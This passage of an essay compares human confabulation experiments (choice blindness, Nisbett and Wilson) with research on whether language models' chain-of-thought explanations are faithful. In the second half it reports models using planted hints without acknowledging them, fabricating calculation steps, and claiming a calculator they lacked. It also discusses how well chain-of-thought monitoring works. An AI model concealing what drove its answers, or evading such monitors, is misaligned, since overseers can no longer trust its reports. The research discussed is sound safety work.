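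On average, the students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended, compared with 56 per cent for the stops that the accomplice left to them. They rated the forced stops as more intended when the word came one or five seconds beforehand than when it came much earlier or just afterwards, as the theory predicts.

The evidence is thin. The accomplice couldn't always steer the cursor to the right place, so Wegner and Wheatley had only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students supplied ratings for all four timings. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Even for the stops they were free to make, the students' average rating was only a little past the middle of the line, which is reasonable for a stop that two people made together. Critics have suggested that the students didn't experience their thoughts as causes, and only felt that they were helping to move the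 board.

It is also unclear what the students got wrong. They probably didn't help to steer the cursor on the forced trials, because when they were free to stop where they liked, hearing an object named didn't bring their stops noticeably closer to it. But many said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the objects they heard named. If a student had just found the swan when the cursor stopped on it, she may have intended to stop there. She would then have been right about her intention and wrong only in thinking that it had stopped the cursor.

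The result makes it more plausible that overhearing praise of Maria could strengthen Anna's impression that she had been about to propose Maria. But the students were rating a stop that had just happened, whereas Anna's colleague asks about something she never did.

### Choices that people seem to remember

In *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice*, Kühn and Brass (2009) had participants press a button quickly in response to a cue. On some trials, a second signal meant that they should hold back, and on others it meant that they should decide for themselves whether to press. When participants pressed after the signal to decide, Kühn and Brass asked whether they had decided to press or had just failed to stop in time. Participants sometimes said they had decided, although their reaction times suggested they had failed to stop. Kühn and Brass conclude that people sometimes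 judge only after acting that they chose to act.

The participants were right that they had intended to press the button, since they set out to press it when the cue appeared. They seem to have been wrong about the process, because they thought they had reconsidered and chosen to go ahead. Paul holds that people know what they intend by deciding, but if someone can seem to remember a decision that never took place, her confidence that she decided doesn't guarantee that she did. Paul could reply that the participants had only a fraction of a second to decide, and that people usually have more time for decisions such as whether to paint a kitchen.

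In another experiment, people had to choose one of several options quickly, before the experimenters drew attention to one at random. When the experimenters did this soon after people thought they had chosen, people reported choosing that option more often than expected by chance. Some of them had presumably not finished choosing, or had misremembered their choice. This is more worrying for Anna than the experiment with the mouse, because people seem to have been wrong about what they had already settled on. But the effect occurred when attention was drawn to an option soon after the apparent choice, and it may not extend to something she overhears several minutes later.

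People can also misremember an attitude they held a week before. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment like the one on tuition fees, except that Bem and a colleague had recorded the students' opinions a week before the essay. Writing against their own view changed the students' opinions. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinions. Students in the comparison group remembered their earlier opinions without difficulty.

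The students' answers from the week before show that they were wrong about their own past opinions. This makes the experiment an unusually clear case of mistaken reports about a past attitude, and it supports Child's realism. The experiment concerns an opinion, but Ruth could make the same sort of mistake if she came to dislike green kitchens and then said that she had never wanted one.

### Swedish voters and their altered answers

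Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, went further by altering participants' answers. Near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked people in Malmö and Lund to mark on a line which of the two main coalitions they meant to vote for and how certain they were. The participants then rated their agreement with twelve statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol tax. For 113 of the 160 people analysed, the experimenter watched them answer and secretly filled in a second set of ratings that favoured the other coalition. He stuck this set over theirs as he took back the form.

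The experimenter had changed about seven answers per person, and he asked people to explain some of them. Someone who had wanted a higher petrol tax might now have to say why she wanted a lower one. People corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Almost half corrected nothing, and only one person suspected a trick. People who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, were no better at noticing the changes.

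The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant. In 92 per cent of cases, the total put participants on the opposite side from the one they had started on, and they accepted it as their own. When he asked again how they would vote, their average answer had moved 16 millimetres towards the altered total on a 100-millimetre line. In the comparison group, whose answers he had not altered, the average moved less than 2 millimetres.

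Hall and colleagues report that 48 per cent of people were willing to consider changing sides, including 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. About 35 per cent changed category: 10 per cent switched coalition, 19 per cent became undecided, and 6 per cent went from undecided to supporting one side.

These numbers are weaker evidence about memory for intentions than they might seem, because the experimenter never altered the original mark for voting intention and never asked people to remember it. A woman who ends up favouring the other coalition may have changed her mind after seeing what she took to be her own opinions. If so, both her statements about how she meant to vote were true when she made them. She was mistaken about which policies she had endorsed a few minutes earlier, but she had a form in front of her that appeared to record her answers, and many people would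 trust such a form over their memory. To test her memory of the intention, the experimenter could have taken the form away and asked which way she had meant to vote when she sat down.

The change in voting intentions may also depend on the setting. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in how people intended to vote. They also found that people were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. People may have retained some trace of their original answer, or the altered answer may have fitted badly with their other opinions.

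*Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily. The proposed explanation is that people treat their answers as their own behaviour and infer the reasons behind them, much as Bem's theory predicts.

### Identical stockings and a power saw

Nisbett and Wilson invited 52 passers-by to take part in a consumer survey of four identical pairs of stockings laid in a row. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. They praised the knit or sheerness of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look. Nisbett and Wilson aren't sure why it mattered, but they suggest that people may have carried over the habit of looking at everything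 before they buy.

A shopper who said that her pair was sheerer was wrong about the stockings, but she may still have been right about her reason. If the last pair she looked at seemed sheerer to her, she may have chosen it for that reason, and its position may have made it seem sheerer. The experiment shows that she was unaware of a cause of her choice, but not whether she thought about sheerness before she chose or only when the interviewer asked her to explain.

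In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name the first example they thought of in various categories. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked to explain their answers, students said things like "My mother uses Tide". They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all of them. The students probably didn't have reasons for their answers that they could have reported. A word came to mind, as Maria's name may have come to Anna because somebody had mentioned her ten minutes earlier.

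People also report influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people make both kinds of mistake because they judge what would be a plausible cause. If someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, he considers why people usually enjoy parties, decides that he must have liked the guests, and perhaps checks that none of his enemies were there. To support this, Nisbett and Wilson compared participants' reports with the guesses of observers who had only read about the experiment. For the word pairs, the two groups tended to agree about which words would have an effect, and both did slightly worse than chance at identifying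 the words that did. Nisbett and Wilson infer that participants had no better source of knowledge than the observers.

They acknowledge some of the weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. The researchers also didn't interrupt anyone in the middle of a decision or train people to attend to their thinking, so they can't show that people could never report it accurately.

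### The wrong photograph

The trick with the Swedish voters' forms developed from an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published in 2005. A participant looked at photographs of two faces and pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter then handed her the photograph and asked why she had chosen it. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give her the face she had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes citing a feature only that face had, such as earrings. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents this method, called choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

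The participant can't have chosen a face for its earrings if it had none, so the photographs reveal false reasons more reliably than the stockings did. But not every explanation given after a swap is false. If she says that she liked the smile, she may be remembering why she chose the original face, or correctly describing what she likes about the one she was shown afterward.

The participant is also wrong about what she chose a few seconds earlier, which makes the experiment more like Anna's case. But she is holding a misleading photograph and has no reason to suspect a trick, whereas nobody gives Anna a false transcript of her sentence. The participant might do better if the experimenter asked her to describe the face she chose before showing her anything.

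The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied how patients explained their choices after surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. In one test, the half of a patient's brain that controls speech saw a chicken's foot while the other half saw a snowy scene. The patient then picked out related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The half that controls speech had no access to the snowy scene, and when asked why he had chosen those pictures, the patient said that the foot belonged to the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

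His explanation of the shovel was wrong, and he didn't seem to think he was guessing. It is less clear that he failed to know his own reason, because the half of his brain that could speak was explaining what the other half had done. His case shows how easily a person can produce an explanation without the relevant information, but we can't infer from it how often people with undivided brains do so.

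### What the shoppers could have known

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When Smith and Miller reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to what had influenced them. They proposed asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

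Smith and Miller also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's thesis was impossible to refute, because when people explain themselves correctly, Nisbett and Wilson say that those people happened to apply a correct theory. Participants who did better than observers would presumably know something more, so comparing the two groups seems to offer a way to test the thesis. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, reply that this comparison is confounded, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If Helen says she laughed because of a joke's last line, an observer who has read the joke may well guess the same, but it doesn't follow that Helen was guessing.

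Adair and Spinner also think the results may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. A student who watched a film while a power saw ran outside, and then heard an apology for the noise, might have thought it polite to agree that the noise spoiled the film a little.

Peter White, another critic, returned to the dispute ten years after Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review from that time questioned Nisbett and Wilson's notion of a process and whether anyone had found an unambiguous test of introspective access. The same article reports that Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

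The stocking experiment shows why such a test is hard to find. The effect of position could be detected only in the whole group of shoppers. Some of those who took the right-most pair would have taken it wherever it lay, so they were right to say that its position hadn't influenced them. Since nearly everyone denied the influence, some people must have been wrong, but the experimenters couldn't tell which ones. To know whether position had influenced her, a shopper would have needed to know what she would have done if the same pair had been on the left, and Helen has no special authority about that sort of question either.

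*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, arguing that sceptics have confused a decision process with its causes, and introspection with reasoning about the decision or looking back on it. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one without being aware of what made it stand out. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of introspection in general. But a shopper who says "I chose it because it was sheerer" usually means that the sheerness made the difference, and she can be wrong about that even if she describes every stage of her thought correctly.

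### Asking sooner or asking better

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports that people make while working on a task, such as thinking aloud during a multiplication. People doing this are saying what they are already attending to, so they need no theory about themselves. Reports made afterward are less reliable, because people forget steps and fill in others. When people are asked why they did something, their answers are even less reliable, because the question prompts them to work out an explanation.

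This is compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found, since they questioned people afterwards. It also has limits. A shopper thinking aloud might say that one pair felt softer, but not that its position on the right was affecting her. And Anna couldn't have thought aloud about the end of her sentence while she was saying the beginning.

In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. The interviewer steered them away from general explanations and back to what they had looked at, felt and done. With this help, participants noticed 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and her colleagues take this to show that people can gain access to processes of which they are usually unaware. A more cautious explanation is that going over the choice helped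 people remember the face they had chosen, which would be enough to notice the swap whether or not they had described their reasons correctly.

Adam Morris and his colleagues have used a method that needs no trickery. It resembles what the accountant could do with Helen's last fifty appointments. Suppose that Helen scores each applicant roughly like this:

score = (a × quality of references) − (b × salary)

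If she usually hires the applicant with the highest score, researchers can estimate a and b from her choices and then ask her how much each consideration counted. In a paper that Morris and his colleagues circulated in 2023, people made many choices between options with several features, and on average their reports of how much each feature counted agreed well with the weights the researchers had estimated.

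People might achieve this by noticing a pattern in their own choices, so they should be compared with an observer who has seen the same choices. But the result counts against the idea that people are generally very bad at saying what matters to them. It needn't conflict with the stockings result, because Helen thinks about references and salaries when she chooses, whereas a shopper probably doesn't think about left and right. A shopper can know how much she cares about price without knowing that she tends to buy whatever she looks at last.

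### Mistakes that each model can accept

Nichols and Stich can accept the results about stockings, detergents and power saws without changing their model, because their monitor doesn't track causes. The errors of students who misremembered their opinions from a week earlier are somewhat harder to explain, because the students all had reason to make their past opinions resemble their present ones, and ordinary forgetting doesn't explain that. Nichols and Stich could say that the monitor correctly detected a student's present opinion and that she assumed she had always held it. The experiment with the randomly highlighted option, in which people reported a choice they thought they had only just made, is the hardest for them to explain. They would have to say that the choice was still incomplete, or that the memory of it was already unreliable.

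The self-interpretation view predicts that people will make mistakes about themselves when the available cues are misleading, as the altered forms and swapped photographs were. Carruthers cites choice blindness as evidence for the view. The accurate reports of weights fit it less easily, though he can say that people interpret themselves well when they have plenty of good evidence. The Argentine voters' lower confidence suggests that they still had some evidence of their original answers. These findings don't refute the self-interpretation view, but to support it over its rivals, a researcher would have to give an observer nearly all of the participant's evidence, including her inner speech and feelings. The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had only a written description.

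Wright's judgement-dependence covers what people attentively judge that they intend now, and hardly any of these experiments test that. A Swedish voter who says at the end that she intends to vote for the other coalition may intend exactly that. Wright also doesn't have to defend people's beliefs about what caused their choices. The altered policy answers are harder to reconcile with the Default View. If a woman sincerely says that petrol tax should go up, and ten minutes later argues that it should go down, a defender of that view has to explain two conflicting avowals. She may have changed her mind without noticing, or one of her statements may not have expressed a real opinion. Her later conduct might show which, but the experiment ended too soon to observe much of it.

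False reasons are a more serious problem for Moran and Paul, because they think a person can know her reason by deciding on it. They can reply that the woman with the wrong photograph mentioned the earrings after she had chosen, and that naming a detergent takes no deliberation. Their view applies best to someone like Helen, who weighs references and salaries before she makes an offer. A better test of all these views would be to record someone's intention and reason while she is deciding, then ask her about both a week later without showing her any false evidence. She might remember that she meant to hire Daniel but give a different reason from the one she wrote down.

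## Whether a language model's explanations match how it reached its answers

Researchers can rerun a language model's choice, which nobody can do with Helen's. Suppose a firm gives a model the applications that Helen read, and the model recommends Daniel, citing his references. Researchers can make the references worse and see whether the model still recommends him. They can repeat this hundreds of times and also inspect the model's activations.

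The model may explain its answer before or after giving it. If the remark about references is in the chain of thought, the model wrote it before naming Daniel, so the remark may have helped cause the recommendation. If the model named Daniel first and mentioned the references only when someone asked why, the remark can't have caused the recommendation, but it could still be true. As a model writes later words, it can draw on values it computed while processing earlier ones, so an explanation given afterwards could in principle reflect how the model reached its answer.

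Many recent systems are "reasoning models", which developers train to write a long chain of thought and then a separate reply to the user. The reply may include a shorter explanation.

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered "95". When asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares this explanation with what happened inside the model.

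The researchers couldn't read the process directly from the model's activations, because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. So they trained a network that is easier to interpret to imitate part of the model. It consists of "features", which tend to respond to one recognizable thing each, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer.

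The researchers found that the model adds 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes only the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model needs both paths to reach 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

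The last-digit feature was also active when the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the answer.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine a 6 and a 9 to get a final 5. But it leaves out the rough estimate, and nothing the researchers traced corresponds to carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where the schoolbook method is presumably common, and learned to add in a different way. Someone who knew nothing about the model would probably have guessed the same method, much as observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments tended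 to guess the same explanations that participants gave.

The explanation is therefore wrong as a report of the process, but it is still a good justification of the answer. Wittgenstein's painter could likewise justify his patch by comparing it with the sample only after he had painted it. The mismatch is between the steps the model reports and the steps it took, so it doesn't bear on whether the model's "+" means plus or quus.

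The example doesn't show that models' explanations are generally false. The researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, their imitation network is imperfect, and they chose to present cases that worked. The example also doesn't show that a chain of thought would have been false. The model had to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out the schoolbook steps. If it had written "carry the 1" first, it could have used those words to work out the tens. Nor does one false explanation show that models have no access to their own activations. Researchers test for that access more directly by inserting a known concept into the activations.

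### Planting a hint

Because tracing so often fails, many studies of faithfulness change the prompt instead and check whether the chain of thought mentions the change. In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the sample answers in a pattern. The bias shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention it (described in Young's *Lie to Me*, 2026).

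Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Suppose a question has four options and the model picks C. The researchers ask the question again, adding "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model still picks C, they set the case aside, because the hint had no visible effect. If it switches to A, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion and relies on it. The basic measure is:

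faithfulness = switches to the hinted answer that the chain of thought acknowledges ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

A model may also switch to A by chance, so Chen and colleagues adjusted their scores for this. Their six kinds of hint also included a claim that the model had given this answer before, a tag containing the supposed answer, and a message about unauthorized access to the system.

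According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement only modestly before it levelled off.

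Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Across 498 questions, hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from about 40 to 90 per cent across models, and the larger ones weren't consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it.

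Young also searched the chains of thought and the final replies for words such as "professor". On average, these appeared in about 88 per cent of the chains of thought but only 29 per cent of the replies. The prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to list everything that had influenced them, so Young's suggestion that they suppress the acknowledgement is too strong. Still, a user who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

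### Who decides whether a hint counts

Young thinks DeepSeek-R1 may have scored higher in his test because his hints were more explicit, because the model had changed, or because his judge was more lenient. The judge in these studies is usually another language model that reads the chain of thought. Young used two methods of judging. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, a program first looked for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods gave these rates of acknowledgement:

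| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the expert's opinion, probably because a model can mention the professor in its chain of thought without relying on him. The method also affects how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first on the phrase-based method, with 98.9 per cent, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young concludes that a faithfulness score isn't an objective property of a model.

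*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* supports him. This replication, which relied heavily on an automated system from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also found DeepSeek-R1 far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had. But when Claude 3 Opus, an older model, judged the same chains of thought, the score was close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Nobody had independently established which judge was right.

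Chance can also make a model look as if it used a hint without saying so. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time but answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, these 16 answers might have looked like unacknowledged uses of them.

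The Redwood replication found that all thirty models it tested acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, but it fell to 19 when the analysis left out questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. Some of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore probably came from models solving the problem themselves. Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, which avoids most of this difficulty.

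### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Another test changes the chain of thought but not the question. In one example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 30 per cent of an invented population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. Asked what percentage of the whole population owns at least four, the model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072 and chose 7.2 per cent.

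The researchers cut chains of thought like this one after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, the written steps made no difference. In another version, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. When they changed 24 per cent to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67 per cent instead of its original answer.

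The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. Without writing any reasoning, the model could already answer between 82 and 96 per cent of the science questions, but only 28 per cent of the algebra problems.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited just from processing more text before it answered. Its accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the model was using the reasoning's meaning, not its exact wording.

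These tests show whether the chain of thought affects the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it describes the process correctly. A model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 before writing anything and then write out the same multiplication. The text would be accurate, but cutting it wouldn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues similarly point out that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled need not be unfaithful.

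A low score may also mean only that the question was easy for the model. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger and more capable models on most of the tasks they studied. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which re-examines their measure, notes that a mid-sized model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) depended on its reasoning more than smaller or larger models did.

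### Leaving out the hint

A chain of thought can fail to mention a hint and still help to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many researchers have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A few sentences can't describe all the operations a model carries out at once. When Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints, at least 80 per cent of the resulting changes of answer counted as unfaithful because the reasoning didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced that reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of their tests, and in up to 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases.

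They also asked each model the same question 128 times. Suppose that n of its attempts switch to the hinted answer and that c of those mention the hint. If one picks k of the n attempts at random, the chance that at least one mentions the hint is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For hints from a professor, one model's chance came close to 90 per cent with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more attempts as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

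This is weaker evidence than it looks. If 10 attempts out of 100 mention the hint, the formula gives an 84 per cent chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it. But someone who reads a single chain of thought has only a 10 per cent chance of learning about the hint. If Helen admitted in one conversation out of ten that the salary had influenced her, we wouldn't say that her other nine explanations just lacked detail.

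Another analysis by Zaman and Srivastava provides better evidence, indicating that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly through the chain of thought. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly suggests that such reasoning often isn't purely rationalization after the fact. A hint that the answer is A might lead the model to write more about the advantages of A, and those sentences might then lead it to choose A. The position of the stockings may have influenced shoppers' choices in the same way.

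Their title responds to another paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of how a model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent research papers using chains of thought treat them that way. In its sample, 16 of the 42 medical papers did. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, so the two positions are closer than the titles suggest. A doctor who wants to know what influenced a diagnosis needs to know about the hint, whether leaving it out of the chain of thought counts as incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

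Models' explanations sometimes fail to match their reasoning even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked whether it is shorter, and argue differently each time. At least one of those arguments can't be a straightforward account of how the model weighed the facts. Reasoning models did better than other models on such tests but still sometimes failed.

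### Tracing a chain of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also traced chains of thought inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model was finding the square root of 0.64, and the traced features showed it using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. When the researchers changed the answer the user proposed, the model still calculated that the square root of 64 was 8.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and appeared to have guessed the number. In another, the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, the next step in the problem. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the user's 4 and to the 5. When they weakened the features for either number, the model became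 less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the chain of thought ended at the new answer instead.

This case shows a limit to Zaman and Srivastava's defence, because a written step can help to cause an answer and still misrepresent where that step came from. The suggested answer influenced the final answer through the written reasoning, since the model got 4 from 0.8 × 5. But the chain of thought presents 0.8 as the cosine, when the model had worked backwards from 4 to get it.

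The tracing gives more detail than the other tests but is still incomplete. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, and the researchers can't rule out that the model calculated the cosine in some way their method missed. They also chose problems where they already had a clear idea of what might be going wrong.

### Tasks that need the written steps

METR argues that we should think of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's reasoning. Most people can add 36 and 59 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Similarly, a model that can't decode a difficult clue without writing should leave some sign of the decoding in its chain of thought.

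To test this, METR gave three reasoning models mathematics problems they had failed to solve in ten attempts, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer would almost certainly have come from the clue. Some clues stated the answer. Others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured how hard a clue was by asking the model to decode it immediately, without a chain of thought.

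METR distinguished a strict standard of faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue, from a relaxed one, which only requires it to show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This chain of thought fails the strict standard because the model cites a made-up dream instead of the clue, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

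The models often failed the strict test, even on difficult clues. But among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test too. It couldn't be sure about those three, because the model might have solved the original problem.

METR then gave another model the problem, the chain of thought and the reply, and asked it to detect whether a clue had been used, without showing it the clues or telling it whether there had been any. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well when a clue was so simple that the first model didn't need to write anything about it. Presumably a chain of thought looks suspicious if it reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it. So reasoning text can be informative without being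 a faithful account, much as a colleague might learn from Helen's evasive answer that the salary had mattered.

In a separate replication with eleven models from six families, the models' chains of thought remained monitorable when being unfaithful required more computation. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when a hint required computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate.

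These results support a fairly narrow claim. METR instructed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The detector also had to distinguish hard problems with clues from easier problems without them, so other differences between the two groups may have helped it. METR also accepts that simple influences may not appear in the chain of thought. It gives the example of a model that takes an applicant's membership of a legally protected group into account when reviewing a CV, which would take no written calculation.

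### Models released in 2026

Anthropic said in reports on its newer models that tests with planted hints no longer worked well, because the models seldom used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. All thirty models it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, sometimes followed wrong hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in Chen and colleagues' study. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely acknowledged them.

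For many newer models, including GPT-5.6, outside researchers can see only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out a mention of a hint that was in the original. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between older and newer models comes from their reasoning and how much from what the companies disclose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that monitoring the model through its chain of thought is less reliable than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reliability of monitoring doesn't directly measure faithfulness, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But the company concludes that developers need ways of checking models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

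METR's argument may also become less useful as models change, because it depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped" models, which can pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried more about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning from its text, than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to help set an industry standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

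METR had acknowledged that more capable models or different architectures might not need the written steps. If a model could solve a difficult problem in its activations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59, it could still write out a correct solution, but the problem's difficulty would no longer be a reason to think the model had used those steps.

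## Whether language models can detect their own states and intentions

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 in 36 + 59, an explanation anyone would have guessed. The explanation was wrong, but even a correct one might have been a guess. To show that a language model detects one of its own states, researchers need a report that depends on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The report must also be more accurate than anything another model could infer from the same text. This second requirement tests for privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) treats as important to debates about introspection in language models.

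Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher and the first author of the study that traced 36 + 59, adds two conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as most answers to that question would, and then write "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is true and depends on the right state, but the model may not have registered that state before the word appeared.

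### Reading a thermometer

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan (2025) set a lower standard. They count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't do. They conclude that it was imitating human writers rather than introspecting.

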